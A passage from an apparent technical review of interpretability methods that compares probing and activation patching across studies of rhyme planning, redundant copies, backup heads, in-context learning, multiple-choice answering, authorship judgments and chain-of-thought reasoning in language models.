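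Other evidence supports the result at the line break. Gemma's tokeniser makes the comma before the line break a separate token, and patching that comma had almost no effect at any layer. The team also repeated the comparison with steering vectors, using 100 training prompts for each of ten rhymes instead of the five prompt pairs. In Gemma-3-27B, steering at the line break produced the new rhyme in 85–95% of lines across layers 30–40, while steering at the last word lost its effect near layer 30. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, steering at the line break again had no detectable effect.

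At layer 33, the patch's success rate ranged from 40% to 90% across the five pairs. Ma and Rui rightly computed their interval by resampling whole pairs, but five pairs cannot show how the patch would work on very different ones. The difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is large enough to hold despite this limitation, but the 63% is only a rough estimate of how often the patch would work on other couplets.

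The study also covers only one task, so it does not show whether Gemma-3-27B would make a similar handoff when writing prose or code. Ma and Rui do not know why this model differs from the others. They also leave open whether it uses the state at the line break during normal writing or only when someone has patched that state. Their results favour normal use, because patches at the last word stopped working above layer 30. If the model ordinarily took the rhyme from that word throughout, those patches should have kept working.

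### Steering 23 models at the same two positions

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. To steer from one rhyme to another, such as from "sick" to "pain", they computed a steering vector, the difference between the average states for first lines with each rhyme. They multiplied this vector by 1.5 and added it at one token, either the last word or the line break. For each of ten rhymes, they used 85 lines to build the vectors and 20 to test them, and sampled 50 completions per test line.

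Steering at the last word worked in every model. It produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced the correct one, except in the models that rhymed worst without steering. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B. The two studies therefore agree on Gemma-3-27B and on the Qwen and Llama models, despite using different prompts and mostly different interventions.

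The Gemma 2 9B result makes it harder to explain the line break's role by model size alone. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2, but they found no effect at the line break in the larger Gemma-3-12B or the far larger Llama-3.1-70B. How Google designed or trained these two Gemma models may also matter.

Maar and colleagues also tested whether Gemma-3-27B needs the line break, by blocking attention to it, to the last word, or to both. The model still rhymed well when they blocked either one, but rhyming broke down when they blocked both. (When they blocked the last word, the line break must still have been able to attend to it, or the model would have had no rhyme to use.) The line break is thus often sufficient to redirect the rhyme but not necessary for producing one. After the handoff, the model normally relies on the line break, but it can use the last word if the line break is blocked.

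In Gemma 2 9B, the researchers traced the next step, in which rhyme information moves from the end of the first line into the second. After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", the model continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick". Steering at the line break towards the rhyme in "rain" changed the ending to "enduring sun and rain". When the researchers removed the steering vector and patched in only the steered outputs of two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, they recovered 89% of the vector's effect on the word after "enduring". Across four couplets, they recovered between 59% and 93%. Both heads attend to the first line's last word and the line break throughout the second line, but they usually affect the output only near the end of that line.

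### An inert line break in a 2-billion-parameter model

Where a prompt ends can make a token look like a planning site. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, at first reported replicating the Haiku result in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Intervening at one token of a poem raised the probability of "around" in Gemma from almost zero to 46%, while intervening at any other token did nothing. But that token was the last one in the prompt, which stopped just before the rhyming word. An edit there can raise the next word's probability directly, without any plan. In July 2026, Jacopin added a note correcting the claim and reporting that the line break has no causal effect on the rhyme in these models.

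*Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin's follow-up, ended the prompt at the line break so that the model had to write the whole line. With one transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, steering towards "around" at the line break made the model begin the new line with that word in 703 of 720 samples. The number of lines ending in the new rhyme rose from 21 to 38, but many of these lines contained "around" itself, so they could be counted without any planning. Among lines without "around", the number ending in the new rhyme fell from 17 to zero.

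The patching experiment described earlier, in which the line break affected the opening word but not the rhyme, comes from the same paper and does not use the transcoder. The donor's and recipient's states differed, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.925, so the line break held some trace of the word before it. But even when Jacopin patched every layer, the donor's rhyme appeared in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that chance could explain. The experiment could have detected a rate of about 1.4%.

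An inactive line break in a model of this size fits the other results, since Maar and colleagues found a clear effect in Gemma 2 only at 9 billion parameters. But this finding is weak evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Jacopin describes as 100 to 1,000 times larger.

### How Qwen finds its rhyme

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) traced how Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters complete couplets. They used transcoders to build circuits, which map how features influence one another and the output. The larger models show little sign of planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line ending activate and cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line. Attention then brings the features for the rhyme's sound into the second line, where they help select the final word.

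This mechanism would explain why patching the line break had no effect in Ma and Rui's Qwen models. A model that can look up the rhyme when needed does not require a second copy at the line break.

Hanna and Ameisen tested the rhyme features by suppressing them at the end of the first line and amplifying the rhyme features from another couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, while the larger model normally rhymes about 60% of the time. The features therefore affect a word that comes much later.

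The rest of the line changed too, but not in a way that prepared for the new rhyme. The researchers removed the last word from lines written with and without steering, then asked the model to supply it while steering continued. The model was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme for both sets of lines.

### What each study counts as planning

Hanna and Ameisen require a model's internal representation of a word or concept to have two effects before they count it as a plan. It must cause the model to produce that word or concept at least two tokens later, which they call forward planning, and to write a context that leads up to it, which they call backward planning. They argue that decoding a future word is not enough to show planning, because a probe could predict many tokens ahead in a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although that task requires no planning.

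Their second condition excludes cases that might look like plans. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas". This counts as backward planning only if the representation causes the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" would be the obvious next word anyway.

| Study | What has to happen | Do the words in between have to prepare for the rhyme? | Result for couplets |
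|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Rui | Replacing a state redirects the rhyme | No | Line break active only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Maar and colleagues | Steering changes the rhyme and the words before it | Yes | Some planning in all 23 models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | A representation causes both the word and a suitable context | Yes | Forward planning in larger models, little backward planning |

All three find that changing the state at the end of the first line can change a rhyme several words later, at least in larger models. By Hanna and Ameisen's standard, Ma and Rui's handoff is evidence only of forward planning, because Ma and Rui fixed the opening of the second line in their prompts and did not measure whether the remaining words set up the new rhyme. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* is stricter, requiring the representation to influence every token leading up to the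 planned one.

The disagreement over backward planning comes partly from differences between the tests. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, deleted the last word of the second, and had the model fill it in. Every model filled in the right rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words made it more likely. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model still had the first line and the steered rhyme features, which may have hidden a small contribution from the words in between.

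Subject matter could explain some of what Maar and colleagues found. A first line about a fading light may lead to a second line about darkness, which suggests "night" even if the model never planned it. Their steering results are less open to this objection, because the first line belonged to a different rhyme and the new rhyme still returned about as often as the original did without steering. Together, the studies suggest that preparing for a rhyme is common but weak in models of this size.

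Hanna and Ameisen found clearer backward planning over a single word. After "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen3-14B has to write "an" before "accountant". When they suppressed the model's features for "accountant", "an" became less likely.

Storing a rhyme sound is different from planning a word. The first line supplies the sound, so a model can store it at the line break without having chosen a word. Lindsey and colleagues made the stronger claim that Haiku planned particular words. Maar and colleagues tested for word planning by steering between "night" and "light", which rhyme. For one test line, steering at the line break changed how often the target word ended the couplet by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma-3-27B. So at least in the larger model, the state at the line break can influence both the rhyme sound and which rhyming word the model writes.

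## Explaining disagreements between probing and patching

In Qwen3-32B, Ma and Rui could predict the coming rhyme with a probe at the line break, but patching that position had almost no effect on what the model wrote. Such disagreements are common and have several possible causes. Before looking for one, the researcher should check that the probing and patching maps are comparable. Both maps should use the same prompts and layer numbering, and the donor and recipient prompts should differ in the variable that the probe predicts. Patching measures changes in the model's own answer, so a probe trained on the correct answer may disagree with the patching map on every question the model gets wrong.

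A patching effect of zero needs a margin of error too. If none of 20 patched runs changes the answer, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

### The four combinations

The table lists possible causes for each combination of results at one position and layer. Freezing a component means holding its output at the value it had in the unpatched run.

| Decodable? | Patch effect? | Possible cause | Test |
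|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model uses the variable here | Patch only the probe's direction: the effect remains |
| Yes | Yes | Something else that differs between the runs has the effect | Use a donor with the same value of the variable but other differences: the effect remains |
| Yes | No | Later positions read the state at a lower layer | Patch the same position at lower layers |
| Yes | No | Other positions hold copies | Patch several positions together |
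| Yes | No | Later layers compensate for the change | Freeze later components and patch again |
| Yes | No | Nothing reads this copy | Check whether the patched value reaches any later position |
| No | Yes | The code is nonlinear | Train a more flexible probe, with a check on its selectivity |
| No | Yes | The patch carries ingredients of the variable | Probe for the ingredients, and vary them one at a time in the donor |
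| No | No | The variable is absent | Run positive controls for both methods: they succeed |
| No | No | One of the methods is too weak | Run the same controls: one fails |

When a probe can decode a state but patching it has no effect, the tests are ordered roughly from least to most work. A full patching map already includes the lower layers, so it would show information moving from one token to another, as it does from the digit to the question mark in the arithmetic example.

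Researchers reach the explanation "nothing reads this copy" by eliminating the others, so it should be tested directly. Suppose a researcher patches B from 2 to 5 at the semicolon, then applies the trained probes to the later positions. If every probe still recovers 2, and joint patches have ruled out redundancy, later positions probably do not take B from the semicolon. Blocking attention to the semicolon should then leave the answer unchanged. If some probes recover 5 but the answer stays at 3, either the model has read the patched value without relying on it, or a later component has cancelled the change.

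### Three copies and a majority vote

When a model stores redundant copies of a value, it is easy to mistake a copy it uses for an unused one. For example, a model might store B at three positions and compute the answer from the value that most of them hold. B is 2 in the recipient prompt, which gives an answer of 3, and 5 in the donor prompt, which gives 6.

| Copies patched | Values of B | Majority | Answer |
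|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 3 |
| One | 5, 2, 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Two | 5, 5, 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Three | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 6 |

A model's answer can depend entirely on copies of the same information at three positions, even though patching any one copy changes nothing. A map made by patching one position at a time would then show no effect at any of the three. Disrupting one copy also changes nothing, because the other two still agree.

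Philosophers of causation have long studied overdetermination, a related problem in which an effect has several causes that would each be enough to produce it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) applies this work to neural networks and argues that methods which change one component at a time systematically miss redundant causes. It also argues that redundancy is rare in everyday examples but very common in trained networks.

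Adding positions one at a time and keeping those that help would fail here, because patching a single position never helps. Testing every pair is possible for a 13-token prompt, which has 78 pairs, but a 1,000-token prompt has 499,500. It is usually better to start by patching all positions, which must reproduce the donor's answer, and then remove positions one by one as long as the answer stays changed. In the example, this leaves two positions. Any pair works, so which two remain depends on the order of removal, and reporting only one pair would make those positions look special.

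Patching several positions together also distinguishes redundancy from a handoff. After a handoff, patching the new position alone changes the answer, whereas if the model takes a majority vote over three copies, the answer changes only when at least two of them are patched together. If the model instead averaged the copies, each patch would move the logits by about a third of the full effect, which a count of changed answers could miss.

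### Task identity spread over demonstrations

*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) reports a pattern of this kind for in-context learning, where a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. Each prompt gave five demonstrations, such as "cat" followed by "CAT", and then a new input. The eight tasks included writing a word in capitals, repeating it, counting its letters and naming its opposite. The main model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers.

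The probes assigned each state to the task with the nearest average state. They identified the task with 100% accuracy at the last demonstration token and at the separator after it, in all three layers reported. This result is not very impressive, because a word in capitals, a digit or "positive" can give away the task by itself. At the first token of the new input, accuracy peaked at 83%.

For patching, Cheng and Zhang averaged the states from ten donor-task prompts and put the average into a prompt for another task. They counted the task as transferred if the model then gave the correct output for the donor task. Patching the last demonstration token or the first token of the new input transferred the task 0% of the time at every layer. Replacing the last demonstration token's state with zeros or random values at layer 14 left accuracy at 100%, so the model did not need that state.

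Replacing many positions at layer 8 gave a very different result for one pair of tasks. With demonstrations of repeating a word and donor states from the capitals task, the model wrote the word in capitals for 96% of inputs when the patch covered all demonstration tokens, and for 94% when it covered only the demonstrated outputs. Patching only the demonstrated inputs transferred nothing. In a separate test of how many positions are needed, patching one to three output positions had no effect, patching ten gave a transfer rate of 10%, and patching all gave 90%.

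These figures are unusually high. Across all 56 ordered pairs of tasks, patching the outputs transferred the task 16.7% of the time on average. Seven pairs reached 50% or more, while 40 stayed below 10%. The successful pairs all came from four tasks with similar kinds of output, and adding a full stop to the output format reduced transfer to zero. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the demonstrations supply a template for the output's form more than an abstract description of the task.

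The samples are small. The 96% comes from 50 inputs for one pair, with an interval from 87% to 99%, and each of the 56 pairs was tested on only ten inputs. The comparisons with three other models also used ten inputs each and gave 40%, 60% and 90%. A result of nine out of ten is consistent with a true rate from about 60% to 98%.

The paper also reports conflicting results for one of its controls. The text gives 0% transfer after shuffling the donor states among positions, but the table of controls gives 55% for the successful pair, compared with 95% for the unshuffled patch. By the table's figures, much of the effect survived when the states were in the wrong positions.

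Redundancy explains the main contrast well, because no single demonstration mattered but all of them together did. But replacing every demonstration state at layer 8 is similar to replacing the demonstrations in the prompt, so a strong effect there is unsurprising. The depth at which the effect fades is more informative. Transfer dropped sharply by layer 12 and was near zero by layer 16, and adding noise to the first token of the new input stopped mattering much at about the same depth. By then, later token states probably already contained the relevant information from both the demonstrations and that first token.

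### Later layers that compensate

A patch can also have little effect because later components compensate for it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) named this behaviour after finding that removing one attention layer caused another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found compensation for many individual heads in the later layers of several models. This compensation was incomplete, so it will usually shrink an effect without hiding it.

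In the names task, backup heads nearly hide the effect of removing other heads. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three name-mover heads from GPT-2 small. The model's preference for the correct name fell by only 0.28 logits, from 2.57, because eight backup heads took over. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

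To find such backups, Gong and colleagues remove each candidate head twice, once with the name movers in place and once without them:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed after } S) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed alone})$$

Here $S$ is the set of name movers, $u$ is a candidate head, and $\mathcal{E}$ is how much removing $u$ changes the output. A backup has a large growth score because it matters only after the name movers are removed. Ranking the other 141 heads by this score picked out the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. The result was specific to the name movers. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave an AUROC of only about 0.40.

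They also tested whether the heads they had found caused the recovery. When they froze these heads at their original outputs, removing the name movers sharply reduced the model's preference for the right name. Researchers studying token positions can make the same two comparisons by patching a candidate position before and after disrupting the main one, and by freezing the later components that might compensate.

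The word "backup" suggests that a component switches on when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many such components are counterweights that oppose a signal all the time. Removing the signal then also removes the opposition. They studied true/false judgments in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, where one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They scaled the signal in these core neurons by a dose $\lambda$, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 removes it and −1 replaces it with the signal for the opposite answer. For a later component $r$, they fitted a straight line:

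$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

$E_r$ is the component's contribution to the right answer, $\text{own}_r$ is the part that does not depend on the core neurons, and a negative $\gamma_r$ means the component is a counterweight. The contribution of a backup that switched on only after damage would stay flat at first and then rise. Of 81 directions tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of at most 9% of each direction's range.

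With so few doses, other smooth curves remain possible. Ahmad and colleagues also chose directions linked to words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ for other directions. In the names task, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights. The other three could be backups of another kind.

A counterweight can make a patch understate a component's contribution. Suppose a component adds 3 to the logit difference in favour of the right answer, its counterweight subtracts 1 and the rest of the model adds 2, for a total of 4. Reversing the component's signal makes it subtract 3, and the counterweight now adds 1, so the total falls to 0. With the counterweight frozen at −1, the total would fall to −2. The ordinary patch therefore lowers the total by 4, although the component's own contribution fell by 6.

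### Patch effects where the probe fails

When patching works but a linear probe does not, the patched state often contains information the model later uses to compute the variable. In the arithmetic prompt, patching the value of B before the first layer changes the answer, although no state contains A yet.

Alternatively, the state may encode the variable nonlinearly, as in the earlier parity example. If patching only the part of the state that the linear probe reads has no effect, but patching the whole state does, the model is using something outside that part.

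Ingredients seem to explain a result from vision. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer, which divides an image into tiles, treats each tile as a token, and takes its answer from an extra token called CLS. Tokens can attend in every direction, so timing here refers only to layers. The 12-layer model counted black squares and rectangles, from one to ten per image, with 100% accuracy.

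| Token | Layers | Probe for the count | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object present in both images | Middle | Weak, but rising | Moves the answer towards the donor's count |
| Object | Final | Above 90% | None |
| CLS | Middle | Above 90% | None |
| CLS | Final | Above 90% | Changes the answer to the donor's count |

In the first row, Huang and Chang took the state of an object from an image with two objects and put it into the same object's place in an image with one. Surprisingly, the model answered 2, although only one object was visible. The object's state must therefore have held information about the rest of the two-object image.

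When the donor image had three objects and the recipient had only the rectangle, patching the rectangle changed the answer from 1 to 2, never to 3, so the rectangle's representation did not hold a complete count. With four objects in the donor, patching the rectangle and one square gave 3 at two layers, but patching the rectangle and two squares never gave 4. These results fit a representation that holds a partial tally, or a sign that other objects are present, which later layers combine into a count.

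The probe may also have been too weak. Huang and Chang trained one probe per layer on object tokens sampled from anywhere in the image, using about 750 training images for ten possible counts. If the model encodes the information differently depending on where the object is, a single probe for all positions would miss some of it.

The other mismatches have simpler explanations. Patching the object tokens after the last layer can't change the answer, because the answer is computed from CLS. Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers, attention is still writing information from the object tokens into CLS, which would overwrite the patched count with the recipient's own. Patching CLS and the objects together, or blocking attention from the objects to CLS above the patched layer, would test this. The team checked the patching patterns on 20 image pairs with one model, so the study shows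 that such mismatches occur but not how common they are.

### Multiple-choice content and symbols

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model must find the right option and then write its letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for these two steps in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Using four-option school science questions, they trained probes at the line break after the last option and at each token of the "Answer: (" that follows.

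In the middle layers, the probes could already identify the winning option at the line break. At the answer tokens, they succeeded only in later layers. The team then shuffled the letters without moving the options and tested the same probes again. At the line break, the probes could still identify the winning option's position but not its letter, while close to the answer they could identify its letter but not its position. The models therefore seem to represent which option wins before they represent which letter to write.

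Patching showed a strong effect on the answer only at a later position. Wong and colleagues replaced only the part of the state that the four-way probe reads. This had a negligible effect at the line break and at "Answer", but a strong one at the final "(". In half of the test, the prompts changed only the letters. The winning option stayed in the same place, so the patch had nothing to change at the line break and could not have had an effect there. The prompts that moved the option texts are a fairer test, and the effect at the line break was negligible for them too. The model might still use the winner at the line break in a form outside the probe's directions, which a patch of the full state could reveal.

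The model may instead take the result from each option separately. Wong and colleagues trained a second probe at the line break after each option to predict whether that option is correct. They then patched these line breaks in two ways, matching options by content or by letter. In the table, 0 means the patch had no effect and 1 means it brought the logit of the donor's answer to its value in the donor run.

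| Options matched by | What differs between prompts | Llama, probe direction | Llama, full state | Qwen, probe direction | Qwen, full state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Letters | −0.01 | 1.02 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Content | Option texts | −0.28 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Letter | Letters | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Letter | Option texts | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.91 |

Patching along the probe's direction worked only when the team matched options by letter. Wong and colleagues take this to suggest that the correctness signal is coupled to the letter, but the experiment's design explains most of the contrast. Suppose the correct answer, white, is option A in the donor and option B in the recipient. Matching by content replaces the recipient's state for white with the donor's state for white. Both states represent white as correct, so the patch changes almost nothing along the probe's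 direction. Matching by letter reverses the recipient's signal, so that option A is represented as correct and option B as incorrect, and the model moves towards answering A.

The high values still show that the model relies on these marks. If later tokens can read the marks option by option, the summary at the last line break may be a redundant copy.

The full state carries more than the mark. When options were matched by content, patching the full state had a strong effect even though the mark stayed the same, so the state probably also contains the letter or the option's place in the list. In Llama, patching the full state by letter worked much worse than patching the one direction when the option texts differed (0.18 against 0.75). Patching the full state also brings in the donor's option text, which conflicts with the rest of the prompt. Qwen showed the opposite pattern, so the two models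 may store their options differently.

### Correct values behind wrong answers

The prompts in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* gave one key a value, such as "apple", and another key a competing value, such as "banana". Next came filler text with the competing word scattered through it 12 times, followed by a question about the first key. There were about 50 possible words, so guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

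The earlier result, in which the probe recovered the right word on 74% of the model's errors, comes from the best of four settings for Qwen2.5-3B. In the other three, which had more filler or gave a single key several values in turn, the probe recovered it on 39%, 35% and 12% of the errors. Each setting used 800 prompts, half of them for training, and the best setting had roughly 200 test errors.

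The same kind of probe scored only 8% halfway up the model and 74% at the final layer, where the model has almost no computation left in which to use the right word. The final-layer state may represent both candidates, the wrong one more strongly, and the probe may have learned to discount the word that the filler repeats. The probe could then reach 74% even if the state contained no clean, unused copy of the answer.

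The researchers also patched late layers, using about 160 pairs of prompts per model. The donors had random filler, and the recipients had the filler that caused errors. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B, patching the attention output at layer 33 raised the right word's logit relative to its competitor by 3.4. Patching the MLP output at the last layer lowered it by 3.3. The paper concludes that late MLPs corrupt the answer, but the result would be the same if the last MLP lowers the logit of whichever word is ahead. It would then lower the right word's logit in the donor run, and patching its output into the recipient would lower that word's logit there too. *The Hydra Effect* described late MLPs that act in this way.

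Restating the right value every 128 tokens raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400 in Qwen2.5-3B with 1,024 tokens of filler. In one setting with 2,048 tokens, however, accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct stayed near zero despite the restatements. Even where restating worked, it gave the model a fresh copy to read nearby, so the improvement does not show that the model could have used the copy found by the probe.

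### Authorship and negated statements

Some models' answers contradict what a probe reads. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Post-training turns a model trained only to predict text into an assistant. The table gives the median sensitivity ($d'$) across models. A score of 0 means the answers do not separate the two kinds of text, and a negative score means the model leans towards "AI" more for human texts than for AI texts.

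| | Chat messages | Newspaper articles | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 1.4 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Answers, base models | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Answers, post-trained models | −0.7 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

The probes' success is weak evidence of any deep sense of authorship, since classifiers based on word frequencies did as well or better. The cues also changed with the type of text. In Gemma 3 and Qwen3, probes trained on newspaper articles reversed the labels on chat messages. A negative score may therefore mean that a model applies one rule everywhere, which works for one kind of text and fails on another, rather than that it has inverted a correct judgment.

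A training experiment supports this. Laubrock fine-tuned the base model OLMo 2 7B on ordinary conversations and about 2,000 news texts with correct authorship labels. Sensitivity rose to 2.2 on the newspaper articles but fell to −0.6 on the chats, although probes could still decode authorship from the chats about as well as before. Across individual chats, the fine-tuned model's answers correlated at 0.68 with the scores of a news-trained probe from the original model.

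Post-training improved answers about negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in all six base models. Two of those models also answered perfectly, but OLMo 2 scored only 0.80 and Apertus 1.5 8B scored −0.88, out of a maximum of 4.54. After post-training, OLMo 2 scored 3.10 and Apertus scored 4.54. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe trained on simple statements classified true negated statements as false and false ones as true, as if it detected whether the city and the country belong together and ignored the "not".

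Laubrock ran the base and post-trained versions on the same prompt and swapped their states at chosen positions to find where post-training had made the difference. This is activation patching with a different model as the donor, so it locates what post-training changed, which may not be where the model stores the judgment. For authorship in OLMo 2 and Apertus, swapping the states of the text at layer 16 of 32 had no effect. Swapping the states after the text, at the question and the answer cue, transferred all or nearly all of the difference.

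The text's states can still matter despite a null result at layer 16, because later positions have already received information from them in lower layers. Laubrock therefore repeated the exchange at 12 layers. In OLMo 2, the text's states had no effect on authorship at any layer. In Apertus, they carried 22% to 64% of the difference up to layer 12, depending on the layer and on which version received the states. The instruction before the text also contributed in the lower layers of both models.

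The exceptions were larger for negated statements. For 100 pairs of statements, the table shows the share of the improvement that the post-trained model's states transferred to the base model.

| Model | Layers in model | Statement's states, at their best layer | States after the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 82% (layer 12) | 97% (layer 16) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 45% (layer 12) | 100% (layer 20) |
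| Apertus 1.5 8B | 32 | 23% (layer 14) | 96% (layer 10) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 19% (layer 11) | 97% (layer 20) |

In OLMo 2, post-training changed how the model represents the statement itself, and the base model's upper layers could use the new representation correctly. The same happened when the statement came before the question, so the change did not require the model to have already processed the question. The statement's share of the improvement fell to 33% at layer 16 and to zero from layer 20, while the share from positions after the statement grew. In Gemma 3 12B at layer 16, the states at the instruction and the question, which came before the statement, carried 90% of the improvement, and the states after the statement carried 9%.

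The effect also depended on which model received the other's states. In Gemma 3 4B, patching the post-trained model's hidden states at the statement tokens into the base model barely helped it, but patching the base model's states into the post-trained model removed nearly all of its improvement at layers 11 and 14. The post-trained states were therefore necessary for the improvement at those layers, but not sufficient. The results for both Gemma models are less certain than the others because the base versions put only about a fifth to a quarter of their probability on the two permitted answers.

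Laubrock had first exchanged states only at layers 8 and 16, where the improvement in OLMo 2 seemed to occur mainly after the statement. The peak of 82% at layer 12 appeared only in the full sweep.

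## Finding when an answer is settled during chain of thought

In most of the experiments described so far, the experimenter chose the text at the probed and patched positions, but in a chain of thought the model generates it. Once the model has written "B=5", the value of B is in the text as well as in the states, and changing an earlier state can change the words that follow. Both facts make it harder to tell when the model settled on its answer.

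### Probes that read the text back

Suppose a model ends its reasoning with "so the answer is C" and a probe at the full stop recovers C. A state usually contains information about the words just before it, so this result does not show that the model had settled on C before writing it.

A result in Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, may have this problem. In one task, the reasoning tracks the number of open brackets. Probes at the end of each step recovered that number from Gemma-2-9B with 82% accuracy, although the model got none of the final answers right. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents the structure without using it. But the team corrupted the steps by changing the number, so the steps apparently state it, and the probes may only have recovered it from the text.

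Probe accuracy can also rise towards the end of the reasoning for this reason. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters to solve number puzzles by trial and error, with special tokens for backtracking and success. Their probes predicted whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC reaching about 0.94 by the end, when the text may already contain the success token. Steering along the directions they found did not reliably help. In the best results for attention heads, it corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 3 or 4 right answers wrong. This is not very surprising, because a general direction for "correct" does not specify which numbers to combine.

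### Interventions that change the text

Changing a state during the reasoning can affect the answer in two ways. The position that produces the answer can attend to the altered state directly, or the altered state can change the words the model writes next, which change the answer. The second can happen even if the state contained no information about the answer. For example, a patch that makes the model write "wait, let me check" may lead it to find a mistake.

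Several tests help to separate these possibilities, and each answers a different question.

| Test | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier on the prompt and the reasoning up to each position | Do the states reveal more about the answer than the text so far? |
| Cut off the reasoning at each position and make the model answer | What would the model answer if it had to stop here? |
| Intervene, but force the model to keep the original text | Given these words, does the answer depend directly on the altered state? |
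| Intervene and let the model write freely | Does the answer depend on the state by any route, including through new text? |
| Paste the new text into a run without the intervention | Is the new text enough to change the answer? |

Suppose that steering changes 60% of answers when the model writes freely, but only 5% when the experimenter forces the original text. If pasting the steered reasoning into a normal run changes 55%, nearly all of the effect passed through the words. (These numbers are invented.)

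The text classifier has to be strong enough for the comparison to be fair. Word counts don't capture how the steps of an argument connect, so a separate language model given the same text is usually a better baseline.

A forced early answer does not show exactly what the model had decided, because producing the answer involves further computation. Stopping abruptly can also change the model's behaviour. *Why2Speak* measured this effect in Qwen3-8B, which had to decide whether an assistant should speak at a given point in a group conversation. Cutting off the reasoning halfway changed 27.7% of decisions, while replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Nearly all the changes were towards speaking, which the model almost always chooses without reasoning, so much of the effect came from disrupting the format. The difference of 12.6 percentage points is better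 evidence that the content of the first half influenced the decision.

### Arithmetic worked out in writing

Kudo and colleagues designed arithmetic problems at five levels of difficulty. They gave the model three worked examples from the same level, showing it how to write out each step. For each level, they trained the probes on 10,000 problems and tested them on 2,000. No arithmetic expression appeared in both sets, so a probe could not succeed by memorising sums such as 2+3=5. They then applied the onset rule with a 90% accuracy threshold.

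The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The third column shows the best probe accuracy anywhere in the problem, before the reasoning began. The last column shows the equation at which accuracy first passed 90%.

| Level | Example | Best accuracy in the problem | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A=1+B, B=2; A=? | A 35.8%, B 100% | A at "A=3", B at "B=2" in the problem |
| 2 | A=2+3, B=1+A; B=? | A 49.2%, B 21.6% | A at "A=5", B at "B=6" |
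| 3 | A=1+B, B=2+3; A=? | A 17.9%, B 50.5% | A at "A=6", B at "B=5" |
| 4 | A=1+B, B=2+3, C=4+5; A=? | A 17.2%, B 47.7%, C 43.7% | A at "A=6", B at "B=5", C never |
| 5 | A=1+B, B=2+C, C=1+2; A=? | A 18.1%, B 22.6%, C 50.6% | A at "A=6", B at "B=5", C at "C=3" |

For every value the model had to calculate for its answer, probe accuracy passed the threshold only at the equation in the reasoning that stated the value. Accuracy rose a few tokens before the value appeared, so the probes were not just detecting a value already written in the text. Eight other models showed the same pattern at level 3.

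The 90% threshold misses some earlier signal. For values that took one calculation, the probes reached 36–51% accuracy in the problem, well above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. For values that took two or three calculations, they reached only 17–23%, which may be little better than always guessing the most common digit. Five of the nine models had exactly the same score for A at level 3, 17.8%, as would happen if their probes had all learned to guess that digit.

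At level 4, the answer does not depend on C. Kudo and colleagues suggest that the model may save computation by not calculating it. But before the reasoning began, the probes did only slightly better for B, which the answer does require, than for C (47.7% against 43.7%). The model may process B and C similarly as it reads the problem, then calculate only B during the reasoning.

### Patching with the written text held fixed

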